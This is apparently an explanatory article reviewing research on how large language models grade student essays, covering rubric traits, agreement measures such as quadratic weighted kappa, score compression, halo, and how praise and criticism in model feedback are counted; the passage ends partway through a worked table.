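# Do LLM essay graders score the rubric traits or follow praise and criticism wording?

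## How a language model grades an essay, and what the question asks

Automated essay scoring uses computer programs to score students' essays. Project Essay Grade, one of the earliest systems, dates from the 1960s. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), written for the testing organization ETS, describes the two steps that older systems follow. One algorithm extracts measurable features from the essay, such as grammatical accuracy or sophistication of vocabulary. A second algorithm turns those features into a score, and its developers tune it to match as closely as possible the scores that people gave to a training set of essays.

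A large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text, can grade an essay without first being trained on graded essays. A teacher can paste in the essay and the scoring criteria, ask for a grade, and get back a number with a paragraph of comments explaining it. Because nobody chose the features the model uses or their weights, it is hard to know what the number measures. It might reflect the qualities named in the criteria, or something merely correlated with them, such as how warm or harsh the comments sound. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) examined six models with this question in mind in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*.

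### Rubrics, traits and raters

A rubric is a written scoring guide. *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments* (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005) uses the word broadly for whatever criteria, scale or descriptions scorers apply to a response. A full rubric lists the qualities to look for and describes each one at every score level. In one task from the Mathew study, school students write a story about patience, and the rubric covers four qualities: ideas, organization, style, and conventions (grammar, spelling, punctuation and the like). A story earns three points for ideas if they are clearly focused on the topic and thoroughly developed with specific details, one point if the focus is minimal and the details are limited or general, and zero if the ideas are off the task or undeveloped.

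Each of those four qualities is a trait. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) point out in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* that people in this field use "rubric", "trait", "dimension" and "criterion" almost interchangeably. They use "trait" for a single scoring dimension and "rubric" for the whole set of traits with their scales and definitions.

In holistic scoring, the rater gives the whole essay one score, even if the rubric mentions several qualities. A 4 out of 6 on a persuasive letter, for instance, might call for adequately elaborated reasons, satisfactory organization, some transitional language and adequate awareness of the audience. The rater weighs these together, and the rubric does not specify how much organization counts relative to detail. In analytic scoring, the rater scores each trait separately, and the total is usually the sum of those scores.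 (Baldwin and colleagues call this "trait scoring" and reserve "analytic" for checklist-like methods, but research on LLM graders mostly calls it analytic.) Holistic scores are a poor basis for diagnosis because a student who gets a 3 cannot tell from the score what went wrong.

Testing organizations train human raters and check their scores. In the process that McCaffrey and colleagues describe, raters study annotated sample responses and pass a test on applying the rubric, and supervisors monitor their scores afterwards. Baldwin and colleagues add that a response should get at least two independent ratings if it is hard to score reliably and much of a student's result depends on it. If the only rater reacts oddly to an unusual essay, the student's whole score is wrong. A human score is therefore an imperfect reference, and the size of its error depends on how carefully the scoring was done.

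An LLM grader, used the way most teachers would use it, gets none of this preparation. It gets the rubric and the essay.

### What the model receives and what it returns

The basic prompt of Mathew and colleagues starts with a system instruction, which the model reads before the user's request. It tells the model to act as an essay grading assistant and states the lowest and highest possible scores. The request gives the question that the student had to answer, then the rubric under the heading "Evaluation criteria". It then asks the model to use the criteria to assign the score within the range that best reflects the essay's quality, and to justify that score in a concise but detailed explanation that refers to the rubric. The essay comes next, followed by the output format, which is a line beginning "Score" and then a line beginning "Explanation".

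For the persuasive letter, students had to write to their local newspaper about the effects of computers on people. The model reads that question, the descriptions of six score levels and one student's letter. It might then return a 4, followed by a few sentences of feedback, such as that the position is clear, the reasons need more specific detail and the transitions are weak. Mathew and colleagues look for praise and criticism only in this feedback.

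The model writes the score before the explanation, which limits how much the explanation can have influenced the score. The model mentions organization or word choice in its feedback partly because the researchers' prompt instructs it to refer to the rubric, so these mentions are weak evidence that either trait affected the score.

The models gave one score and one explanation for each holistically scored letter. For the other two sets of essays, the researchers also asked for a score and a short explanation for each trait, although the template in their appendix has only the single score line. They did no training and kept each model's default settings because they believe most educators will use LLMs this way. They also tried two prompt variants, one that names the student's school grade and one that includes two example essays with their human scores.

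### The essays and the models

The essays come from two public collections. ASAP, the Automated Student Assessment Prize, began as a competition on the data-science site Kaggle and contains essays by American students in grades 7 to 10. *DREsS* (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2025) contains English essays by university students learning English as a foreign language, collected from writing courses at a college in South Korea.

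| Set | Task | Essays | Average length | Score range | Human scores per essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP Task 1 | Persuasive letter about computers | 1,783 | 410 words | 1–6, holistic | Two raters |
| ASAP Task 7 | Story about patience | 1,569 | 192 words | 0–12, sum of four traits | Two raters |
| DREsS | Argumentative essays on various questions | 1,917 | 361 words | 3–15, sum of three traits | One instructor |

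The three DREsS traits are content, organization and language, each scored from 1 to 5 in half points. Eleven instructors scored their own students' essays after training with a scoring guide and practicing a common standard on two sample essays. Each essay has only one rater, so agreement between instructors can't be measured. Yoo and colleagues count 22 essay questions, while Mathew and colleagues count 59. Kucia and colleagues, who dropped entries with missing text, ended up with 1,979 essays from the same subset.

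A more important gap is that the DREsS rubric, as Mathew and colleagues print it, describes only good work: a well-developed paragraph, a very effectively structured argument, and sophisticated control of vocabulary. It doesn't describe an essay that earns a 2 or a 3.5. The instructors had training sessions to fill that gap, but the models had no such guidance.

The Task 1 raters scored essays holistically, so the original data contain no trait scores. Mathew and colleagues take them from *ASAP++* (Mathias and Bhattacharyya, 2018), for which annotators later scored the ASAP essays on attributes such as content, organization, word choice and sentence fluency. Yoo and colleagues criticize these annotations because most essays had a single annotator, who was not an expert in writing instruction. The Task 1 rubric that the models read does not set out these traits as categories, and it does not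 mention spelling or grammar. Mathew and colleagues list five traits for Task 1 in their summary of the data but search the feedback for seven. The extra two are presumably transitions and awareness of audience, which the rubric does mention.

The six models are GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, and Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Scout from Meta. In the study, "GPT-4" means GPT-4.1 and "GPT-5" means GPT-5 mini, which is a smaller model than GPT-5. Much stronger models exist as of December 2026, and the results may not carry over to them.

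### Three things "rewarding praise" could mean

Mathew and colleagues found that a model's scores rise with the praise in its own feedback and fall with the criticism. They also found that these scores agree only weakly with human raters' scores.

This question is easily read as "LLM graders reward praise wording", which is ambiguous in a way that matters a lot to students and teachers.

The claim that scores follow praise and criticism could mean only that graders write warmer comments on high-scoring essays and harsher ones on low-scoring essays. Mathew and colleagues tested this claim, which requires only counting the praise and criticism in the feedback and checking that the counts move with the scores. A conscientious teacher's feedback would show the same pattern, since good essays deserve both good marks and kind words, and the researchers treat the result as mostly good news, a sign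 that the models' explanations are coherent with their grades. The claim that the praise *produces* the score is much stronger. To support it, someone would have to change the feedback, or the point at which the model writes it, and see whether the score changes.

The phrase could also mean that evaluative wording in what the model *reads* changes the score. Suppose a student ends the letter by saying that this clear and well-supported argument has settled the matter, or a teacher's prompt introduces the essay as the work of an outstanding writer. If the score rises while the argument stays the same, the flattery has influenced the grade. To test this, researchers can have the model score the original essay and a counterfactual copy that differs only in the flattering wording, or score the same essay under two prompts. Mathew and colleagues did not run this test. Their counts of praise cannot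 replace it, because they measure wording in the model's output rather than the effect of flattery in its input.

Kucia and colleagues come closest to testing whether praise or criticism in the prompt changes an essay's score. They had five openly available models score the same essays under a short prompt, with little more than trait names and a scale, and under a long one with the full rubric. On school essays scored holistically on a six-point scale, the long prompt raised Llama 3.1 70B's average from 0.39 points below the human scores to 0.05 below. On essays by English learners, which the model had to score on six traits, the long prompt lowered the average from 0.66 points below the human scores to 0.83 below. Prompt wording can therefore raise or lower scores, but neither prompt praises or criticizes the essay, so the effect of praise and criticism remains an open question.

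The phrase could also loosely mean that the score follows surface features, which a program can count without understanding the argument, such as essay length, sentence length or spelling mistakes. Mathew and colleagues measured some of these and observed that the models gave higher scores than human raters to short, underdeveloped essays and lower scores to longer essays with minor language errors. But length and development go together in real student essays, so separating their effects requires changing the length without changing the content.

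*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on an LLM-based scoring system for short answers. The experimenters duplicated the text of each response, which raised the average length from 54 words to 107, and the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82. The drop is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but a grader that simply rewarded length would have given higher scores. Duplication is a crude form of padding, though, and a sensible human grader might also take off marks for it, since repetition is itself a fault.

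The rubric determines whether a grader should score a surface feature such as spelling. Task 7 includes spelling in its conventions trait, so a model that takes off points for misspellings there is following the rubric. In Task 1, the rubric's text supports that deduction only where the errors make the letter awkward or hard to read.

### Wording against traits

Testing whether a grader follows wording over the rubric traits requires cases in which the two point in different directions. If trained raters give two letters identical marks for content and organization, but the model's feedback on one is noticeably warmer, does the model also give that letter a higher score? If the feedback on two letters is equally warm, but the raters consider one much better organized, does the model score that one higher?

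The praise and criticism analysis by Mathew and colleagues cannot separate the effect of a trait from the effect of the wording about it, because it counts sentences that praise or criticize a named trait ("the organization is clear"). A model that judged organization accurately and reported that judgment faithfully would produce many sentences praising organization alongside high scores. So would a model that chose a score from a general impression and then wrote compliments to match. The researchers also used an attribution method called SHAP to estimate how much each kind of mention contributes to the score, but the counts of mentions were the only inputs. Human trait scores exist for all three sets of essays, but the analysis left them out, so it could not test whether the traits explain the model's scores better than the wording does.

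McCaffrey and colleagues point out that reading and math test scores often correlate strongly, although reading and math are different skills. Similarly, praise can correlate strongly with essay scores whether the grader attends to the rubric traits closely or barely at all.

A fair comparison of the traits and the feedback's wording needs a measure of the traits from outside the model, and the human trait scores are the obvious candidate. But their quality varies across datasets. In Task 7, two raters scored each essay using a rubric that includes the traits, while Task 1 relies on annotations added years later and DREsS on one instructor per essay. Where the human scores are noisy, they capture only part of an essay's real organization or development, and the model's feedback may pick up some of the rest. The wording would then seem to explain the model's grade better than the traits do,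 even if the model had scored only the traits.

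## Comparing the model's scores with human scores

Suppose a human rater gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The model ranks the essays correctly and gets the distances between them right, but every score is one point too high. Whether this counts as good agreement depends on the measure. Mathew and colleagues use three measures, and one can make a grader look incompetent when another shows that it is only harsh.

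### Three measures of agreement

In the formulas below, H is the human score for an essay, M is the model's score for the same essay, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average.

Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line:

r = covariance(H, M) / (SD(H) × SD(M))

It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores any constant offset, so in the example r = 1.

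Normalized mean absolute error is the average size of the disagreement, as a share of the scale:

error = average of |H − M| / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The model in the example is off by one point each time. On a scale from 1 to 6, that is an error of 1/5, or 0.20.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the squared disagreements with those that chance would produce, if someone dealt the model's scores out to the essays at random:

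QWK = 1 − (average of (H − M)² over the actual pairs) / (average of (H − M)² over all possible pairs)

Because of the squaring, a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. In the example, the actual average is 1. Pairing each of the four human scores with each of the four model scores gives 16 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 56, an average of 3.5. So QWK is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. (Textbooks usually write QWK with a table of score combinations and a weight of (i − j)² / (k − 1)² for each cell, where k is the number of score levels. The result is the same.)

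A little algebra connects QWK to the correlation:

QWK = r × 2 × SD(H) × SD(M) / (SD(H)² + SD(M)² + (mean of H − mean of M)²)

The factor multiplying r is 1 only if the two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, and otherwise it is smaller. A model can get a low QWK by ordering the essays badly, by scoring too harshly or leniently, or by using too little of the scale. Subtracting one point from every score completely fixes the example, but this kind of adjustment can't fix a bad ordering.

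### Agreement in the Mathew study

The table lists QWK, correlation and normalized error, in that order, for the base prompt. These metrics compare the model's scores with the first human rater's scores on the two ASAP tasks and with the instructor's scores on DREsS.

| Grader | ASAP Task 1 | ASAP Task 7 | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 0.72 / 0.72 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.72 / 0.09 | none |
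| Llama 2 | 0.28 / 0.54 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.40 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.45 / 0.24 |
| Llama 3 | 0.30 / 0.57 / 0.25 | 0.19 / 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.19 / 0.32 / 0.18 |
| Llama 4 | 0.15 / 0.47 / 0.37 | 0.14 / 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.34 / 0.46 / 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 / 0.12 / 0.56 | 0.04 / 0.22 / 0.38 | 0.20 / 0.34 / 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.21 / 0.42 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.41 / 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 0.14 / 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.16 / 0.31 / 0.16 | 0.19 / 0.36 / 0.21 |

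On ASAP, the two human raters agree with each other at a QWK of 0.72, while the models agree with the human raters at a QWK between 0.01 and 0.30. On DREsS, the best model agrees with the instructor at a QWK of 0.34.

For the two human raters, QWK and the correlation are equal, so they use the scale in nearly the same way. Every model's QWK is below its correlation, often by half or more, so a large part of the weak agreement comes from the level and spread of the models' scores. The rest comes from ordering the essays differently, since even the best model correlation on ASAP, 0.57, is well below the human raters' 0.72. GPT-3.5 is the most extreme case. On Task 1, it gives mostly 1s and 2s, differs from the human score by 2.8 points on average, and ranks the essays in an order that barely matches the human ranking.

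Newer models are not consistently better. Llama 4 agrees with the raters less than Llama 2 and Llama 3 do on Task 1, but it is the best of all six models on DREsS. GPT-4 does better than GPT-3.5 on nearly every measure. Compared with GPT-4, GPT-5 has a smaller error on ASAP, a larger one on DREsS and lower correlations everywhere. But "GPT-5" here is GPT-5 mini, so its comparison with the full-size GPT-4 is weak evidence about progress between generations.

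Adding two example essays with their human scores to the prompt raised QWK in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and essay set, and raised the correlation in 15. The examples therefore helped more than the researchers' summary suggests, which calls the gains modest and inconsistent. The size of the QWK gain did vary, from 0.19 to 0.46 for Llama 3 on Task 7 but only from 0.28 to 0.30 for Llama 2 on Task 1. The one exception was Llama 4 on DREsS, where QWK fell from 0.34 to 0.30. On ASAP, all models still fell far short of the second human rater.

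Naming the student's school grade usually made little difference. The exception was Llama 2 on Task 7, which asked for stories about patience. Its QWK rose from 0.17 to 0.36, but its correlation with the first rater slipped from 0.40 to 0.39 and its average error grew slightly. The most likely explanation is that Llama 2 began to use more of the scale, so the rise in QWK alone is weak evidence that it became better at judging the stories.

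The models also agree with each other. On Task 1, Llama 3 and GPT-4, which come from different companies, have a QWK and a correlation of 0.73 each, about the same as the two human raters. Random noise can't produce this agreement, so both models are responding to something in common in the letters that the human raters weigh differently.

### Two essays with perfect human scores

Some of the disagreement between human and model scores has more to do with the data than with the grading. Mathew and colleagues print several essays with large gaps between the two scores, including two Task 7 stories that the human rater gave 12 out of 12.

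In essay 19052, the family is about to get a dog, and the narrator resolves to be patient. Everyone else rushes to the door when the father's truck arrives, but the narrator waits calmly and gets to hold the puppy first. Llama 2 also gave this story 12 points, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 gave it 9, and Llama 3, Llama 4 and GPT-4 gave it 7. Four of the six models gave it only 1 of 3 points for conventions.

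The story does contain slips, such as "their" for "there" and a missing apostrophe. It also contains errors the student didn't make. To protect students' privacy, the organizers of ASAP replaced names, places and dates with tokens, and the replacement caught some ordinary words too. Where the student presumably wrote "can't", the model's input has "@CAPS1't", and the same token replaces "can" three more times. The human raters presumably read the story without the tokens. The rubric's top level for conventions also requires usage appropriate to the grade level, but the base prompt doesn't mention the student's grade. Any of these could explain the 1 for conventions.

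Essay 17891 is a plainer case. The text looks like a failed transcription. It has a few broken sentences about wanting a movie on an iPod, with runs of question marks where words should be, and it stops with "Multiple words @CAPS3". GPT-5 gave it 3 out of 12, with zero for ideas because the text never discusses patience, and advised the student to remove the placeholder tokens. Mathew and colleagues present the essay as a disagreement about relevance and writing quality. But no sensible rater would give full marks to the text the model received, and a 12 from the model would have been more worrying than its 3.

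The researchers chose these essays because the gaps were large, so the examples can't show how common such faults are. Faulty tokens are not the main cause of weak agreement, because the models also agree weakly with the instructors on the DREsS essays, which contain no faulty tokens.

### Score compression and regression to the mean

At the bottom of the scale, the models err in the other direction. One short DREsS essay recommends exercise as a hobby for students, in broken English and with hardly any argument. The instructor gave it 3 out of 15, the lowest possible score, and the six models gave it between 4.5 and 7.5. Mathew and colleagues noticed that the models often credit such essays for addressing the question.

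To see whether this is a general pattern, they subtracted the human score from the model's score for every essay and grouped the essays by human score. The differences tend to be positive for essays with low human scores, shrink as the human score rises, and turn negative at the top, roughly along a straight line. The researchers conclude that LLMs systematically compress the scale. (On Task 7 most models are harsh enough that nearly the whole line lies below zero.)

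Part of this pattern would appear even if the models didn't compress their scores at all. It would also appear with an equally good third human rater, whose scores had the same mean and spread as the first two raters' and a correlation of 0.72 with each. Of the essays that the first rater scored two points above average, some are that good and others were scored generously. The third rater doesn't repeat the first rater's errors, and so scores this group only 0.72 × 2 = 1.44 points above average, which looks like underscoring by 0.56 points. Among the essays that the first rater scored two points below average, the third rater appears to overscore by the same amount. This effect is called regression to the mean. If Mathew and colleagues plotted this rater the way they plot their models, the result would be a straight downward line.

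The ends of the scale add to the effect, because a model can only match or overrate an essay that human raters gave the lowest score, and can only match or underrate one they gave the highest.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) includes a check that removes the regression effect. The study audits LLM graders for the classic rater faults, as testing organizations do with human raters. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays, 350 from each of four ASAP sets; the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through. Every model scored every essay it was given at least three times. The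 models returned only numbers, so any faults the audit found cannot come from praise or criticism that a model had just written.

Each ASAP essay has two independent human scores. Sunkavalli groups the essays by the first rater's score, then compares the model's scores with the second rater's. The second rater's errors are unrelated to the grouping, so the model's and the second rater's scores both regress toward the mean, and the regression cancels out in the comparison. If the model still scores the weak group higher than the second rater does and the strong group lower, it is compressing the scale, not just regressing toward the mean.

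All eleven models still compressed the scores on sets 1 and 7, placing weak and strong essays closer together than the raters did. The median compression was 0.72 points on a scale five points wide for set 1 and 3.28 points out of 12 for set 7. As a control, Sunkavalli put the first rater in the model's place, and the slope on these two sets went in the opposite direction, so rater error does not explain the compression. The models did not compress scores on set 2, and on set 8, which consists of long narratives, they spread weak and strong essays further apart than the raters did, by a median of 2.04 points out of 25.

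Sets 1 and 7 are the two ASAP tasks that Mathew and colleagues used. Their conclusion holds on those tasks, though the size of the effect does not, and it doesn't hold for LLM graders in general. Nobody can run the check on DREsS, because each essay has a single rater. The same problem affects the ENEM essays, which are scored out of 1,000. There, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Sunkavalli treats those figures as upper bounds.

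The audit also shows more clearly how newer models compare with trained people. On the four ASAP sets, the best model's correlation with one human rater ranges from 0.51 to 0.69, while the second rater's correlation with the first ranges from 0.62 to 0.77. On set 8 the best model beats the second rater, 0.69 to 0.62, and its typical error is slightly smaller. On the other three sets, the two human raters are clearly closer to each other than any model is to them. The models' overall harshness also varied far more than the two raters' did.

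### Where the harshness falls

An overall score can hide large differences in how a model treats the traits. Kucia and colleagues examined this in April 2026 using three essay collections. ASAP 2.0, a newer set, has 24,728 source-based school essays with one holistic score each. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by English learners, scored on six traits. They also used 8,487 essays from DREsS. Their strongest model was Llama 3.1 70B, which outperformed the much larger 405B version.

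The table shows that model's average difference from the human score and its QWK, first with the short prompt of trait names, then with the full rubric. The correlations are not in the paper. They follow approximately from its figures for QWK, average difference and spread, by the formula that connects QWK to r. (They are approximate because the published figures are averages over two parts of each collection.)

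| Trait | Short prompt: difference | QWK | Implied r | Full rubric: difference | QWK | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, holistic | −0.39 | 0.53 | 0.62 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 | −0.55 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.73 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| ELLIPSE, vocabulary | −0.55 | 0.28 | 0.44 | −0.67 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| ELLIPSE, phraseology | −0.74 | 0.25 | 0.47 | −1.07 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
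| ELLIPSE, conventions | −1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 | −1.03 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.95 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| DREsS, language | −0.50 | 0.46 | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| DREsS, organization | −0.24 | 0.39 | 0.42 | −0.40 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| DREsS, content | +0.18 | 0.39 | 0.42 | +0.02 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

On ELLIPSE, the model scores grammar and conventions a full point lower than human raters do, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the short prompt, its cohesion scores are close to theirs. The harshness is so consistent that samples of five ELLIPSE essays were usually enough to detect it. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive mistakes as long as the message is clear. They also suggest that the prompts may push models toward the standard of an ideal native speaker by leaving out the writer's age and first language.

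The model orders essays by grammar almost as well as by cohesion, with implied correlations of 0.50 and 0.58. QWK is much lower for grammar (0.20) than for cohesion (0.57), mostly because the model scores grammar about a point lower than human raters do. On DREsS, the model is harshest on language, but it orders essays better on that trait than on any other. Its average score for content is close to the human average, but it orders essays poorly on that trait.

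The same goes for the effect of the prompt. Kucia and colleagues conclude that short keyword prompts generally beat full rubrics when a model has to score several traits, because long descriptions of many traits interfere with each other, and that the full rubric helps with a single holistic score. The strongest model's QWK figures fit this, except for content on DREsS. But the implied correlations hardly change between the two prompts, whether QWK goes up or down. For cohesion, the full rubric cut QWK from 0.57 to 0.41 but left the ordering of the essays as it was. The longer prompt mainly changed how harshly the model scored and how widely it spread its scores.

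The advantage of short prompts is also less general than the conclusion suggests. All five models did better with the short prompt on DREsS, but on ELLIPSE two did better with it, two did worse, and one did the same. The DREsS rubric may be part of the reason for the difference, since it describes only excellent work. A model that applies it literally could mark down every ordinary essay, and all five models did score more harshly when the prompt included it.

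Harsh grading of grammar and conventions may also explain why the models in the Mathew study scored long essays with minor errors lower than human raters did. Mathew and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a grammar and spelling checker, on the essays with the highest possible human score. It flagged errors in every one, mostly in spelling, and the models often mention such errors in their feedback. On the ASAP essays, the checker may well have counted some privacy tokens as misspellings. The researchers note that the available data can't show whether human raters forgive small errors in well-developed essays.

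### Halo

Trait scores are useful for diagnosis only if the grader judges each trait separately. Halo is the tendency of a grader's overall impression to influence every trait score, so that a likable essay gets good marks for both organization and grammar. It is hard to measure because students who organize well often also spell well, so strongly correlated trait scores can be accurate.

Sunkavalli therefore first removes the part of the trait scores that overall quality explains. A many-facet Rasch model, a standard statistical tool for studying raters, estimates how good each essay is overall, how harsh each grader is and how difficult each trait is, then uses these estimates to predict every trait score. The residual is the amount by which a grader scored a trait of an essay higher or lower than predicted. Residuals for two traits correlate if, for example, a grader who scores an essay's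 organization higher than predicted also tends to score its grammar higher than predicted. The average of these correlations is the measure of halo.

For the twelve models on the ENEM essays, halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The planned comparison was with trained human raters, whose pooled halo on the trait scores of ASAP sets 7 and 8 was 0.15. The models' average exceeded this by slightly more than 0.10, the threshold Sunkavalli had set in advance. Taken at face value, these results show that LLM graders have more halo than trained human raters.

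But the models had scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the people had scored English essays on other traits. So Sunkavalli had the models score the traits of the ASAP essays and analyzed those scores together with the human ones. The result reversed, with the models' median halo on set 7 at 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On set 8 it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No model exceeded the higher human value on either set.

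This doesn't establish that the models have less halo. The same human scores gave values between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analyzed the human raters alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 in the joint analysis. One likely reason is that the models far outnumber the two people in the joint analysis, so the estimate of an essay's overall quality mostly reflects the models' scores. A human rater whose overall opinion of an essay is higher than the models' scores will then be above the prediction on every trait, and the statistic counts that as halo. Sunkavalli considers the question open and points out that he might never have run the second check if the first result had been less welcome.

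In a separate experiment, which doesn't depend on the comparison with people, six of the cheaper models scored 125 ENEM essays again, with a separate request for each competency. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six models. So when a model gives all the trait scores in one reply, part of the agreement among those scores comes from the shared reply. Sunkavalli had not planned this experiment in advance, and it covers few essays, but the effect is large. Mathew and colleagues asked for all the trait scores and comments on an essay together, so a remark about organization in their data may partly reflect the model's overall assessment of the essay.

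### University essays, and the pull of surface features

*AI in University Assessment*, a report from the UK project OpRaise, tested newer models on longer and harder material. The psychologist Deborah Talmi led the team, which included Yael Benn. The team used 761 psychology essays by 125 undergraduates at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, which examiners had formally marked on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were current in April 2026, though stronger ones have come out since.

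The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the models put an essay in the same degree class as the examiners 63% of the time for Cambridge, 53% for Nottingham and 35% for Manchester Metropolitan. This ranking reflects the spread of the marks more than the models' grading ability. Cambridge's marks had the narrowest range and Manchester Metropolitan's the widest, and when most essays fall into one or two classes, a grader who always gives a middling mark will often match the examiners' class.

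Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, compared the models with that kind of grader, using a baseline that gives every essay the average mark. They tried 27 prompts on each model with 153 of the essays, varying how much of the rubric the model saw, what it was told about the usual distribution of marks, and how it had to reason before giving a mark. At the three universities, the baseline's typical error (the root of the mean squared difference) was 6.95, 11.44 and 7.02 marks. The best combinations of model and prompt reduced this to 5.84, 9.74 and 6.40, but these figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the combinations using the same essays. The worst combinations did worse than the baseline, with errors of 10.94, 13.89 and 10.19.

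No single prompt design worked everywhere. The amount of rubric text mattered most for Gemini, and the way of reasoning mattered most for GPT and Claude. At two of the three universities, the best combination included a warning that LLMs tend to squeeze marks toward the middle. When the team applied each model's best prompt to the full set of essays, the marks were still compressed. On average, all three models gave essays with a human mark of 75 several marks less, and essays with a human mark of 50 several marks more. Some of this will again be regression to the mean, since the comparison uses only one mark per essay.

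Models sometimes give higher marks than people on average. Smith, Shore and Francis had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays on seven criteria, using four different prompts. The AI marks were typically higher than the human ones, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026).

In OpRaise, all three models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had a wider vocabulary or used more complex sentences. The team calls the models "oversensitive" to these features compared with the examiners, but the university's account doesn't give the size of the effect. The three features also tend to occur together, and with better arguments, so marks on unaltered essays can't show which of them a model responds to.

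On the school essays in ASAP 2.0, by contrast, Kucia and colleagues found that word count correlates more strongly with human scores (0.71) than with Llama 3.1 70B's scores (0.47). They interpret this as a sign that the model follows the rubric's content criteria, while people confuse length with quality. Noise in the model's scores would explain the gap equally well. Those scores correlate with the human scores at only about 0.6, so if they were just a noisy copy of the human scores, their correlation with length would be about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43, close to the 0.47 observed. People may also have good reason to score longer essays higher, since longer essays tend to be better developed.

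On DREsS, the correlation with length is almost the same for the human scores (0.37) and the model's (0.39). On ELLIPSE, as in the UK study, the model's scores follow length more closely than the human scores do, though the correlation is still modest, at 0.33 against 0.18. Noise can't explain this difference, since it would make the model's correlation lower than the human one.

Mathew and colleagues compared essay length and readability with the human scores, measuring readability with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. In all three sets, essays with higher human scores are much longer, while readability changes little from one score level to the next. They suggest that the models give short essays too much credit because a weak essay of a few plain sentences reads as easily as a good one. They did not test whether readability raises a model's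 score, and compression alone would also raise the scores of short essays, because most short essays are at the bottom of the human scale.

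## Counting praise and criticism in the feedback

To compare feedback with scores, researchers have to turn comments into numbers. Mathew and colleagues did this with aspect-based sentiment analysis. *EduRABSA* (2025), which presents a public dataset of education reviews, describes this as a fine-grained method that identifies opinions and the things or attributes they are about. In a sentence such as "the ideas are clear but the spelling is careless", it should find praise for the ideas and criticism of the spelling, whereas ordinary sentiment analysis gives the whole sentence a single label.

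### From a paragraph to a count

For each set of essays, the researchers read 50 feedback texts from different models and listed words that refer to each trait. For DREsS, the content list has ten entries, including "reason", "example" and "argument". The organization list also has ten, including "transition", "flow" and "coherence device". The language list has sixteen, including "vocabulary", "grammar" and "word choice".

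A program then splits each feedback text into sentences and reduces the words to their dictionary forms, so that "reasons" matches "reason". If a sentence contains a listed word, the program passes the sentence and the word to a classifier. The classifier is a version of DeBERTa, a language model far smaller than the graders, trained further to judge sentiment toward one named thing. The model's Hugging Face page, *deberta-v3-base-absa-v1.1*, gives the example of a sentence praising a phone's camera, which the user submits once with the word "camera" and once with "phone".

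The classifier returns positive, negative or neutral, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Mathew and colleagues kept only the positive and negative predictions with a confidence above 0.9. These are the praise mentions and criticism mentions.

For the charts that compare feedback with scores, they reduced these mentions to one verdict per trait for each essay. They took a majority vote among the mentions of each word, then another among the words for the same trait. They used the raw counts for the proxy model, which predicts the grader's scores from the feedback.

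The two methods can disagree. Suppose the feedback praises the "organization" three times and criticizes the "flow" and the "transitions" once each. The raw counts are three praise mentions and two criticisms. The vote counts each word once, so with one positive word and two negative ones, the verdict on organization is negative. The votes also discard quantity, since an essay with one compliment and an essay with five get the same verdict. Mathew and colleagues say the voting protects against classifier errors, but it protects only the charts, and the raw counts have just the confidence threshold.

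### Essay 2108 by hand

Essay 2108 is the short DREsS essay on exercise as a hobby, which the instructor scored 3 out of 15. GPT-4 gave it 5.5, with 2 for content, 2 for organization and 1.5 for language. Its feedback has six sentences, which the table shortens and matches to the DREsS word lists. The last column is a human reading, not the classifier's output.

| Sentence | Listed words | Trait | Reading |
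|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers the question, and links exercise to health and social benefits | none | none | Praise, but not counted |
| 2. Content lacks strong reasons and detailed examples; argument underdeveloped | content, reason, example, argument | Content | Criticism |
| 3. Weak organization, abrupt transitions, disjointed ideas | organization, transition | Organization | Criticism |
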